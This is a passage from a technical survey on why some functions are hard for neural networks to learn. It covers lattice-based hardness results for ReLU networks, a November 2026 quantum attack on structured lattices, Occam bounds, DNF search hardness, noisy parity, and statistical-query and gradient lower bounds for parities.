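The assumption also implies that small neural networks of ReLU units are hard to learn. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with 0. Theorists often study these networks on Gaussian inputs, with each number drawn from a bell curve, and many learning algorithms work in that setting. A hard function of bits can be carried over to Gaussian inputs by treating each number's sign as a bit. A ReLU network can't compute a sign exactly, because its output can't jump, so Daniely and Vardi used networks that push the output to 0 when an input is too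 close to zero for its sign to be clear. A labelled bit string can be turned into a labelled Gaussian example by giving each bit a random size and adjusting the label in the same way. An algorithm that learns the networks would therefore also learn the original function.

This construction needs three hidden layers. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number to two. It starts from learning with rounding (LWR), a version of LWE that rounds values instead of adding random errors. For example, if the exact value of an equation is 73 modulo 100, the learner is told only that it lies in the seventies. The labels are then a fixed function of the input, so noise can't explain a learner's failure. The paper proves that an efficient learner for these two-hidden-layer networks would give a quasi-polynomial algorithm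 for LWR.

Chen and colleagues also showed that networks with one hidden layer are already hard to learn when the inputs are uniform bit strings. If LWE is hard, ReLU networks of some constant depth can't be learned efficiently on Gaussian inputs, even when the learner can choose inputs and query their labels. With one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, however, an efficient learner that uses queries exists. Chen and colleagues left open whether random, noise-free examples are enough for efficient learning in that case. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved hardness when the labels contain a small amount of Gaussian noise, under a continuous version of the LWE assumption.

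### Two hidden layers and general lattices

When the modulus is only polynomially large, the standard proof that LWR is as hard as LWE requires a limit on the number of examples, set before the parameters are chosen. This is a weakness in LWR as a foundation, because a learner may use any polynomial number of examples. In *Information Loss Is All You Need* (November 2026), Qian removed this limit by rounding differently.

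An input in Qian's family is a table M of random numbers from 0 to q − 1, with d rows and N columns, where q is an odd prime. The secret s is a list of N such numbers. The label is computed as follows:

1. Multiply M by s modulo q, which gives a list v of d numbers.
2. Put a 0 before and after the first d − 1 entries of v, take the differences between neighbors, and add the last entry of v to the first q differences.
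3. Divide each result by q, round down, and add everything up modulo q.

For example, let q = 3, d = 4 and v = (2, 0, 1, 2). The differences are 2, −2, 1 and −1. Adding the last entry, 2, to the first three gives 4, 0, 3 and −1. Dividing by 3 and rounding down gives 1, 0, 1 and −1, so the label is 1.

Qian proved that no efficient quantum algorithm, given any polynomial number of examples, can tell these labels from random ones unless it can also solve worst-case problems on general lattices. Solving a worst-case problem means solving it on every lattice, so the labels are unpredictable as long as some lattices remain hard.

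The proof starts from Oded Regev's 2005 result that an algorithm for LWE would give a quantum algorithm for those lattice problems. Most of Qian's work goes into changing the errors. A random transformation, chosen without knowing the secret or the errors, makes the errors almost uniform over the lists v whose label is 0 and keeps the inputs exactly uniform. Adding a suitable multiple of one fixed list to v changes its label by any desired amount, so the last step is to choose the labels first and shift the noisy equations to match. The shift is right only if a randomly chosen list has product 1 with the secret, which happens with probability 1/q. Otherwise the labels are unrelated to the inputs. This shrinks a test's advantage by a factor of about q, but q is polynomial, so the loss is small enough for the proof to work.

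A ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute the label divided by q. The first layer does the rounding and the second takes the remainder modulo q. Always predicting 1/2 gives an average squared error of about 1/12, or 0.083. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient learner can get the error down to 0.01 with probability 2/3 for every secret. The learner may be improper and may train on a quantum computer, but its final predictor has to be classical. The theorem doesn't cover learners that use quantum examples, which are superpositions of many labelled inputs, or quantum membership queries.

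The Prove2Me project checked four theorems, nine lemmas and three corollaries from the paper in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The checked results cover the full argument from general lattices to unpredictable labels. Qian gives conventional proofs for the two remaining steps, to ReLU networks and to the failure of learners.

With N = 128, q is about 10¹⁴⁰ and d about 10³⁴³, so nobody could write down even one example. Qian chose generous exponents to simplify the proof and expects that a finer analysis would reduce them. The lattice assumption is also strong, because it concerns approximate solutions that may be worse than the best one by a factor of roughly q, and the problem gets easier as the permitted factor grows. As it stands, the theorem establishes how difficulty grows with size but does not apply to any network that people could train.

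The table lists the main results. "Any" in the third column means that the hardness is distribution-free.

| Result | Family | Inputs | Assumed to be hard | Efficient learners excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | Formulas, finite automata, constant-depth threshold circuits | Any | Breaking RSA, or factoring Blum integers | Classical, including weak |
| Kharitonov | AND/OR circuits of some constant depth | Uniform | Factoring Blum integers, in a strong sense | Classical |
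| Klivans and Sherstov | Intersections of nᵋ half-spaces | Any | Shortest vectors in general lattices | Classical |
| Daniely and Vardi | DNF formulas with a slowly growing number of terms | Any | Breaking local pseudorandom generators | Classical |
| Daniely and Vardi | Finite automata, depth-3 AND/OR circuits | Uniform | The same | Classical, including weak |
| Daniely and Vardi | ReLU networks, three hidden layers | Gaussian | The same | Classical |
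| Chen and colleagues | ReLU networks, two hidden layers | Gaussian | LWR, even in quasi-polynomial time | Classical |
| Arunachalam and colleagues | Constant-depth threshold circuits | Uniform | Ring-LWE | Quantum, with membership queries |
| Arunachalam and colleagues | Depth-2 threshold circuits | Any | LWE | Quantum |
| Qian | ReLU networks, two hidden layers | Uniform grid | Worst-case problems on general lattices | Quantum, with classical examples |

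### The November 2026 attack on structured lattices

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by an AI model, for certain lattice problems with algebraic structure. It had shown the results two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers. According to the group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack covers "some versions" of ring-LWE and of module-LWE, a related problem that combines several ring-LWE-like components. These versions use power-of-two cyclotomic rings, the type of structure found in the US post-quantum standards. For a fixed number of components of size n, the attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, n^O(log n).

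The attack doesn't break the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that the standards use components of size 256, 512 or 1,024, and that the speedup appears only at far larger sizes. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest standard settings, because the hidden constants are so large. With all of those constants set to 1, n^(log n) at n = 256 would be just 2⁶⁴.

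Hardness proofs for learning, though, are asymptotic, so even an impractical attack can contradict their assumptions. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that ring-LWE and module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. In a later update, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), he added that the running time also grows exponentially in a polynomial of the number of components, and that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve this.

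Arunachalam and colleagues used ring-LWE in three results, each with a different assumption. The first is that quantum learners can't learn constant-depth threshold circuits in polynomial time if no polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves ring-LWE. A quasi-polynomial attack doesn't contradict that assumption. The second result also rules out quasi-polynomial learners, but it assumes that no quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm solves ring-LWE, which is now false for the versions the attack covers. The third is that quantum learners can't do much better than the algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan on AND/OR circuits. It assumes that solving ring-LWE in dimension d takes nearly 2^√d steps, but the attack is much faster on the same versions. Neither of the last two assumptions has been refuted for ring-LWE over other rings.

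Breaking a hardness assumption doesn't automatically produce a learning algorithm, and nobody has used the new algorithm to learn threshold circuits. Qian's theorem gives a separate reason, based on general lattices, to think that polynomial-time learners can't learn these circuits from random classical examples, but it doesn't replace the part about quantum membership queries. Ring-LWE was already a questionable foundation before November. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) noted that the main proof of its hardness assumes that worst-case problems on highly structured ideal lattices are hard, and argued that no expert would still recommend relying on this assumption.

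Several results in this section, including those on intersections of half-spaces, depth-2 threshold circuits and Qian's ReLU networks, rest on general lattices or plain LWE, so the attack does not apply to them. The result on Chen and colleagues' two-layer networks rests on plain LWR, which also has no ring structure, although its link to LWE is incomplete. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and that other results in the same release strengthen their theoretical basis. Plain LWE also supports a much stronger version of Kearns and Valiant's result on formulas. Qian reports that in 2026 Ding, Jain and Komargodski used plain LWE to build pseudorandom functions that logarithmic-depth circuits can compute. Any such circuit can be rewritten as a polynomial-size formula, so if LWE is hard, Boolean formulas are unlearnable on uniform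 inputs, even with membership queries.

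## Hard to learn compared with hard to fit

Every family in the previous section has small circuits, and a large network could match any training set drawn from one of them. The proofs rule out only the prediction of new labels. When people call a function hard for a neural network, they may have any of five questions in mind:

- Expression: can a small program, circuit or network compute the function?
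- Fit: can a model reproduce the labels in its training set?
- Form: can an efficient algorithm find the best rule of a prescribed form, such as a formula with three terms?
- Method: does one particular training method predict new labels?
- Prediction: can any efficient learner, using any method, predict new labels?

A score near 50% in an experiment shows only that the method tested failed to learn SHA-256 parity. The expectation that the function is unlearnable is a much stronger claim, that no practical method can predict the parity of unseen inputs noticeably better than chance.

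### Expressing the function and fitting the labels

SHA-256 parity is easy to express. For a message that fits into one block, the algorithm performs about 600 additions of 32-bit numbers. At five gates per bit, these take about 96,000 gates, and the remaining logic brings the total to roughly 125,000. A ReLU unit can replace a gate. For two bits a and b, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals a AND b, and a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A deep network with about 125,000 such units would therefore score 100%, and anyone could work out its weights from the published standard. (A network with few layers might have to be far larger, because the 64 rounds happen one after another.)

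Fitting the labels is also easy, even when there is no pattern to learn. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random class. A network with 1.6 million parameters, trained without regularization, still reached 100% on the training images. On new images it scored 9.78%, about the same as guessing. Trained on the true labels, also without regularization, the same network reached 100% on the training images and 85.75% on new ones. Training on random labels required no change to the learning-rate schedule and took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

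Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + d parameters can fit any labels on m different inputs with d coordinates each. The first d parameters turn each input into a single number, chosen so that no two inputs get the same one. Each input then gets its own hidden unit, which outputs 0 for every input with a smaller number. Setting the units' output weights in order, from the smallest number up, makes the network match each input's label without changing its output on earlier inputs. For the benchmark's 200 strings of 100 bits, 500 parameters are enough, whether the labels come from SHA-256 or from coin tosses.

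Training on random labels can teach a network something about the inputs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on randomly labelled images sometimes did better when later trained on real labels, because their weights had aligned with the main directions in which the images vary. Uniformly random bit strings vary equally in every direction, so the inputs in the SHA-256 task have no such structure.

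### When a good fit guarantees good predictions

A perfect fit is informative if the learner chose from so few rules that a bad one would be unlikely to fit by accident. This idea gives the Occam bound, the bound for short programs from the first section. Suppose a program is wrong on more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The probability that it labels m random examples correctly is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |Σ|ᴸ programs of L characters, so the probability that any bad one fits is at most |Σ|ᴸ e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

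ε = (L ln |Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The full bound has ln(2L²/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), because the learner doesn't know the length in advance and has to divide δ among all possible lengths.

For a program of 200 characters, an alphabet of 128 symbols and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the numerator is 970 + 34, or about 1,005. With 100,000 examples, the error is at most about 1%. With 200 examples, the bound is 5, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound drops below 50% only at about 2,000 examples. Almost all of the numerator comes from the program's length, and relaxing δ to 1% would lower it by only 18.

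The program's length depends on the programming language. In a language without Python's ready-made hash routine, a program for SHA-256 parity might need 2,000 characters, and the bound on the error rate at 100,000 examples would be just under 10%. Either way, a shortage of data can't explain why learners fail with that many examples.

The same calculation is useless for a large network. The image classifier's 1.6 million parameters, at 32 bits each, take about 53 million bits to describe, compared with 50,000 training images. Yet such networks do predict real images well. A common explanation is that training prefers simple models among all those that fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that this explanation appeals to the classical theory without support from its theorems. Those theorems connect good predictions to the simplicity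 of a whole class of models, not to the simplicity of the one model that training produces.

The Occam bound concerns a single short program, but it holds only if the language is fixed before anyone sees the data, which limits the number of short programs. Otherwise, someone could invent a language that gives a memorized table of labels a one-letter name. A network that fits SHA-256 labels perfectly and looks simple by some measure has therefore not been shown to predict labels for new inputs.

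A short description thus guarantees good predictions once the learner has found the program, but it doesn't help the learner find that program. Servedio writes that rules fitting the data "may be hard to come by".

### Finding a rule of a prescribed form

Sometimes the search is hard only because the learner has to output a particular kind of rule. Three-term DNF formulas, which are ORs of three ANDs, are the standard example. Servedio shows that finding one that fits a set of examples is as hard as coloring a graph's vertices with three colors so that no edge joins two of the same color. Deciding whether such a coloring exists is NP-complete, so an efficient method for finding the formula would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

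Take a graph with four vertices and the edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. Each vertex becomes an example with label 1, which has a 0 in that vertex's position and 1s elsewhere, so vertex 1 becomes 0111. Each edge becomes an example with label 0, which has 0s at both its ends, so the edge 1–2 becomes 0011. One valid coloring makes vertices 1 and 4 red, vertex 2 green and vertex 3 blue. Each color then gives a term that contains the variables of all vertices *not* of that color:

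(x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄).

The formula is true on every vertex example, because the term for the vertex's own color leaves out its variable. It is false on every edge example, because the two ends have different colors, so every term includes at least one of their variables.

Any three-term formula that fits the examples can also be translated back into a coloring, by giving each vertex the color of a term that is true on its example. If both ends of an edge had the same color, one term would be true on both their examples. That term couldn't depend on either end's variable, so it would also be true on the edge's example, which is impossible because that example has label 0. A fast method for finding these formulas would therefore give a fast method for coloring graphs with three colors.

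Nevertheless, three-term DNF formulas are efficiently learnable if the learner may answer in another form. Any such formula can be rewritten as an AND of ORs with at most three parts each, known as a 3-CNF. With two terms, for example, (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) is the same as

(x₁ OR x₃) AND (x₁ OR x₄) AND (x₂ OR x₃) AND (x₂ OR x₄).

The learner lists every OR of up to three variables or their negations, crosses out those that are false on some example with label 1, and predicts with the AND of the rest. For 100 variables, the list has about 1.3 million entries, which a computer can easily handle. The same method works for any fixed number of terms k, using ORs of up to k variables or their negations, although the list grows like nᵏ for n variables.

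The larger class of rules is easier to search but requires more data. By the standard bound, about 3,300 examples are enough to guarantee 90% accuracy with 99% confidence if the learner can find a three-term formula. If it uses 3-CNF, the bound rises to about 9.1 million.

Restricting the form of a learner's output can even keep its accuracy close to chance. Servedio reports that, for any constant k, no efficient algorithm can learn all two-term DNF formulas to an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/k if it must output a formula with at most k terms. For k = 100, that accuracy is 51%. The result assumes that randomized algorithms can't efficiently solve every problem in NP. The same formulas are easy to learn if the learner can output a different kind of rule, so this kind of hardness is not evidence that the labels are unpredictable.

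### Parity without noise

Parities separate the question about method from the question about prediction. Suppose the label is the parity of some unknown subset of three input bits. Write sᵢ = 1 if position i counts and 0 if it doesn't. Three examples give three equations modulo 2:

| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

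Adding the first and last equations cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The middle equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The label is the parity of the first and third bits, so the new input 101 has label 0. The learner could also predict this label without finding the rule. The input 101 is the sum of 110 and 011 modulo 2, so its label is the sum of their labels, 1 + 1 = 0.

This is Gaussian elimination, and it scales well. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) notes that solving m equations in d unknowns takes time proportional to md². For 100-bit strings, 110 random examples determine the rule with probability above 99.9%, and the calculation takes about a million bit operations.

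Gradient training usually fails on the same problem when the answer depends on many positions, because the gradients contain almost no information about which positions matter. Singhal and colleagues trained a small language model on 100,000 examples of a rule that elimination would recover from 110, and its accuracy stayed near 50%. That failure was due to the training method, so more runs of the same kind of training on SHA-256 parity can't show whether some other method would succeed.

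### Parity with noise

Now suppose each label is wrong with some fixed probability η below 1/2. This problem, learning parity with noise, has no known polynomial-time solution.

In the three-bit example, a single wrong label can make elimination return the wrong rule. If the last label were 1 instead of 0, elimination would give s₃ = 0, s₂ = 1 and s₁ = 0, which selects only the middle bit. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so this rule, like any other nearly correct selection of bits, predicts no better than guessing.

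With more positions, errors accumulate even if each one is rare. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that the sum of s noisy labels is correct with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)ˢ/2.

For η = 1/4, a sum of two labels is right 62.5% of the time and a sum of ten is right about 50.05% of the time. On 100-bit strings, elimination typically adds about 50 labels to find each unknown, so each result is right with probability 1/2 + 2⁻⁵¹.

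A learner with unlimited time could still find the true parity by trying all 2ⁿ parities on a number of examples proportional to n, because the true one would almost certainly have the fewest errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a faster way. Their algorithm collects far more examples than it needs to identify the parity, so that it can express each unknown as a sum of only a few of them. This limits the noise, but it takes 2^O(n/log n) examples and a similar amount of time. With their choice of parameters, the exponent is about 30 for n = 100 and 200 for n = 1,000, so the problem is feasible at the benchmark's input length but infeasible at ten times that length.

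Vadim Lyubashevsky later reduced the number of examples to slightly more than n, but this raised the running time to 2^O(n/log log n). According to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026), nobody has improved on either running time asymptotically in more than 20 years. The paper also gives an algorithm for a related problem. Given equations with purely random labels, the algorithm certifies that no parity agrees with noticeably more than half of them. It takes about as much time as the search for a hidden parity.

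A different form of answer helps with DNF formulas but wouldn't help here. Suppose a predictor of any kind, such as a neural network, agreed with the secret parity on 55% of inputs. The learner could run it on inputs of its choice, as if making membership queries. An algorithm that Servedio traces to work by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin would then efficiently list every parity that agrees with the predictor at least that often. The list would contain at most 100 parities, and the learner could identify the right one with a few hundred fresh examples. Beating chance by a fixed margin is therefore as hard as finding the secret. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) states the hardness assumption this way, for all efficient classifiers.

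Learning parity with noise (LPN) is equivalent to decoding random linear codes, and the evidence that it is hard comes mostly from failed attempts to solve it. Some proofs link typical instances to the hardest ones, but *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) notes that they "fall well short" of what public-key encryption would need. Learning with errors has much stronger support from proofs of this kind, which are based on lattice problems.

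If noisy parity is hard to learn, other learning problems can be hard too. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (Peng, 2026) considers a learner that sees random members of a set of bit strings. The set is a slightly corrupted copy of one with a hidden linear structure. Polynomially many samples determine the structure approximately. But if noisy parity is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the structure from samples alone, even to within a constant factor. An algorithm that can also check whether strings of its choice belong to the set can find the structure in polynomial time.

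### The five questions compared

In the table, k is fixed and at least 3, the noise rate is constant, and the last row depends on the assumption that pseudorandom functions exist. "Fit" means that a large enough model can match the training labels, including any wrong ones.

| Labels | Expression: small program or circuit? | Fit: can a large model match them? | Form: efficient search for a rule of the original form? | Method: example | Prediction: by any efficient learner? |
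|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Almost never | Yes | No rule to find | Gradient training fits them and scores at chance | No, even with unlimited time |
| k-term DNF | Yes | Yes | No, unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve all of NP | Elimination with k-CNF works | Yes |
| Parity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gaussian elimination works, gradient training usually fails if many positions count | Yes |
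| Noisy parity | Yes, apart from the noise | Yes | No known method | Gaussian elimination fails | No known method |
| Pseudorandom functions | Yes, given the key | Yes | No | Every efficient method fails | No |

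## Proofs about gradient training on parities

Gradient descent usually fails to learn parities of many input bits, although Gaussian elimination finds the rule quickly. The proofs of this failure require no cryptographic assumptions and would hold even if P equaled NP. But they cover only learners that access the data in limited ways, for example through slightly inaccurate averages.

### Learning from averages

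Michael Kearns introduced the *statistical query* (SQ) model in the 1990s to describe such learners. An SQ learner chooses a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. An oracle then returns some number within τ of q's average over the data, and the learner never sees individual examples. For example, q might be 1 when the third bit of x matches the label and −1 when it doesn't, so the answer measures how well the third bit predicts the label.

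Reyzin (2020) explains in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* that about 1/τ² examples, times a logarithmic factor, are enough to simulate the oracle. Every efficient SQ learner is therefore also an efficient PAC learner. Kearns proved that it also tolerates random label noise, so an efficient SQ learner for parities would solve the noisy parity problem. Gaussian elimination isn't an SQ method, because it adds individual examples together.

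Gradient descent fits the model well because each coordinate of the gradient is an average, over the examples, of a quantity that depends on one input and its label. Training usually estimates this average from a mini-batch, a small random set of examples, and sampling error and numerical rounding act as the tolerance.

How hard a family is for SQ learners depends on how strongly its members correlate. With labels written as +1 and −1, the correlation of two functions is the average of their product, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. The *SQ dimension* of a family, for a given input distribution, is the largest d such that the family contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all between −1/d and 1/d.

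On uniformly random inputs, any two different parities have a correlation of 0. If the input bits are also written as +1 and −1, a parity is the product of the bits at its positions. When we multiply two parities, the positions they share cancel, since each bit times itself is 1. For example, x₁x₂ times x₂x₃ is x₁x₃, which is +1 on half of inputs and −1 on the other half. The family of all parities of n bits therefore has SQ dimension 2ⁿ, and the SQ dimension of the family of k-parities is the number of ways to choose k positions from n.

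*Bessel's inequality* turns this into a lower bound on the number of queries. If a set of functions are all uncorrelated with one another and each has an average square of 1, then the squares of any function g's correlations with them add up to at most the average of g². This is the Pythagorean theorem in many dimensions, where the squared lengths of a vector's perpendicular components can't add up to more than the squared length of the vector.

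Any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that multiplies the label by some function g(x). *Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (2025) notes that only the second part matters when the input distribution is fixed. Since g stays between −1 and 1, it can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² parities. The oracle may answer 0 for all the others, and that answer lets the learner rule out only those 1/τ² or fewer candidates.

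There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates for 10 unknown positions among 100. At a tolerance of 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 of them, so a learner needs roughly 1.7 billion queries to eliminate them all. Reyzin gives a general theorem from 1994 that a learner needs at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries to reach a correlation of τ with the target, where d is the number of candidates. For τ = 0.01, that is about 870 million queries to reach an accuracy of 50.5%.

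A large network can reach this count in few training steps, because each coordinate of the gradient is a separate query. One with 1.6 million parameters would make 870 million queries in about 540 steps. Analyzing the gradient directly is more informative than counting queries.

### How much of the gradient depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much the gradient changes with the target function. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the target, and g(x) the list of derivatives of p(x) with respect to each weight. For the squared loss ½(p(x) − h(x))², the gradient averaged over all inputs is

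E[(p(x) − h(x)) g(x)] = E[p(x) g(x)] − E[h(x) g(x)],

where E stands for the average. The first term is the same for every target, so only the second can help the learner. Its coordinate for weight j is the correlation of h with gⱼ. If there are N uncorrelated candidates for h, then by Bessel's inequality the squares of these correlations add up to at most E[gⱼ²] over all candidates. Their average is therefore at most E[gⱼ²]/N. Adding up the weights gives

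average over h of ‖E[h(x) g(x)]‖² ≤ G²/N, where G² = E‖g(x)‖².

The typical size of the useful part is therefore at most G/√N. The network's design affects this bound only through G, so a deeper or wider network is still subject to it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved the same bound for common classification losses.

With 10 unknown positions among 100, 1/√N is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Early in training, when the outputs are close to 0, a mini-batch of B examples has a sampling error of about G/√B. For 1,000 examples, that is 0.03G, or about 130,000 times the signal. Reducing the error to the size of the signal would take about 17 trillion examples. Rounding can also hide the signal. The relative rounding error is up to 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers, a quarter of the signal, and up to 5 × 10⁻⁴ for 16-bit half-precision, about 2,000 times the signal.

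Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on random parities of d bits. The networks had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, which is enough to represent any such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance in a reasonable time.

However, the bound is an average over targets for weights chosen independently of the target, so some combinations of weights and target can still have a large gradient. To prove that training fails, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on a model in which every gradient has an arbitrary error much smaller than machine precision. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon objected in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that a small signal in the average gradient doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a few examples at a time, must fail.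 The right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs.

Singhal and colleagues state a recent bound that covers mini-batches. In their version of SGD, each step changes one weight, and each fresh example contributes a single derivative, rounded to b bits. If the procedure reaches an error of at most 1/4 on every k-parity, with probability at least 5/6, then the number of fresh examples it uses must be at least proportional to

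√N / 2ᵇ.

For 10 positions among 100, √N is about 4.2 million. Ignoring the unstated constant, the bound is about 16,000 examples for 8-bit derivatives, 64 for 16-bit ones, and less than one for 32-bit ones. It therefore shows that the number of examples needed grows with N when the precision is fixed, but it can't by itself explain why a network with ordinary arithmetic failed on 100,000 examples.

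### Cross-predictability and precision

Few families are as perfectly uncorrelated as the parities. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, therefore used an average. Draw two target functions F and F′ independently from the family. Their *cross-predictability* is

E over F and F′ of (E over x of F(x)F′(x))²,

the average squared correlation between two random targets. For k-parities, it equals the probability of drawing the same parity twice, which is 1/N. Abbe and Sandon proved that if the cross-predictability shrinks faster than one over any polynomial, noisy gradient descent on a polynomial-size network can't learn the family in polynomially many steps. Their result also covers SGD with noise or with limited memory for each example.

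The noise in the theorem can be exponentially small. If it were added to the labels instead, Gaussian elimination would still work, so this is a different difficulty from that of noisy parity. Abbe and Sandon expect image recognition to be different because its targets correlate with simple functions. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A randomly initialized network is likely to have some correlation with the color of that pixel, and training can build on that correlation.

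These proofs require some noise or rounding in the gradients. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how the amount needed depends on the batch size. Suppose each gradient coordinate lies between −1 and 1 and is rounded to multiples of ρ, and each step uses b fresh examples. If b is well above log(n)/ρ², SGD on polynomial-size networks is no more powerful than an SQ learner. But if b is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can imitate any efficient algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination.

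At 11 bits of precision (ρ = 2⁻¹¹), SGD with any batch of fewer than 256 examples can imitate other algorithms, and the SQ limits apply only to batches well above four million. Much ordinary training uses batches of fewer than 256. The same holds for gradient descent on a fixed training set, with the size of the whole set in place of the batch size.

The imitation needs a network built for the purpose. Its derivatives carry the answers to chosen queries into the weights, a procedure uses these answers to recover one example at a time, and the rest of the network runs the steps of the imitated algorithm. Picking a standard design with random weights would not produce such a network. The existence of this network still rules out any theorem that no network trained by gradient descent can learn parities.

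The proofs from pseudorandom functions have no such exception, because SGD on the special network is still an efficient learner.

### Networks that do learn sparse parities

Ordinary networks can learn parities that depend on only a few positions, using about as much computation as the theory predicts. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained fifteen types of network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 positions among 10, 20 or 30, with a fresh batch of 1 to 1,024 examples at each step. For every combination of network, batch size, loss function and type of starting weights, at least one learning rate led to 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also learned these parities but needed larger batches and a different optimizer.

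On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly like n raised to a multiple of k, and the exponent was higher on larger problems. SQ learners face a similar limit, because the number of queries divided by τ² must be at least proportional to nᵏ.

Accuracy typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%. Barak and colleagues ruled out lucky guessing as the explanation. If training were a random search, some of the million runs they did of one setup would have succeeded unusually early, but none did. Making networks much wider also didn't speed up learning in proportion.

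The gradient slowly distinguishes the k positions in the target parity from the rest. For a ReLU unit whose weights are all 1, the gradient at each input position is a correlation between the majority function, which tests whether most input bits are +1, and the target parity multiplied by that position's bit. If the position belongs to the target, the multiplication removes it and leaves a parity of k − 1 positions. Otherwise, it adds the position, which makes k + 1. When k is even, the majority function correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the weights at the target's positions move slightly further at each step. When k is odd, both correlations are 0, and the unit needs a bias (a constant added to its weighted sum) before its gradient can reveal the positions.

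The formula for these correlations shows why this works for 4 positions but not for 10. With 101 inputs and a target of 4 positions, the gradient at a right position is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, and separating it from sampling error takes on the order of 3 million examples. With a target of 10 positions, the gradient at a right position is still about ten times the gradient at a wrong one, but it is only about 5 × 10⁻⁸, so separating it from sampling error would take on the order of 200 trillion examples.

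Barak and colleagues flipped up to 49% of the labels at random in a task with 3 positions among 50, and networks still learned the right positions, though it took them much longer. These networks therefore weren't performing Gaussian elimination. With small fixed training sets, some networks reached perfect training accuracy long before they began to predict new labels, a delay known as *grokking*.

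The table compares gradient training on four parity problems. The third column is the bound on the signal relative to G.

| Unknown positions | Candidates N | 1/√N | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 | 19,600 | 0.007 | 100% accuracy (Barak and colleagues) |
| 4 of 30 | 27,405 | 0.006 | 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps (Barak and colleagues) |
| Any number of 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | No progress beyond chance (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues) |
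| 10 of 100 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 50.7% after training on 100,000 examples (Singhal and colleagues) |

A flat curve at 50% therefore does not show that a network will never learn. For a sparse parity, one can estimate how long the flat stretch should last and check whether the run was long enough, but no comparable estimate exists for SHA-256 parity.

### A single fixed parity

All the lower bounds so far concern a target that the learner doesn't know in advance. They average over N candidate targets, which has no meaning when the target is fixed. But networks also fail on the parity of all the input bits, which is a single fixed target. Abbe and Sandon trained a network with three hidden layers on images of 169 squares, each black or white at random, labeled by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. After training on 1,000 images, the network fitted those images but did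 no better than guessing on new ones.

Random starting weights explain part of this, because they treat all input positions alike. If a network with random starting weights could learn the parity of the first half of the squares, it could learn the parity of any other half equally well. So if no network can learn the parity of a randomly chosen half, none with random starting weights can learn the parity of the first half either. This argument doesn't apply to the parity of all the squares, because rearranging the positions doesn't change that parity.

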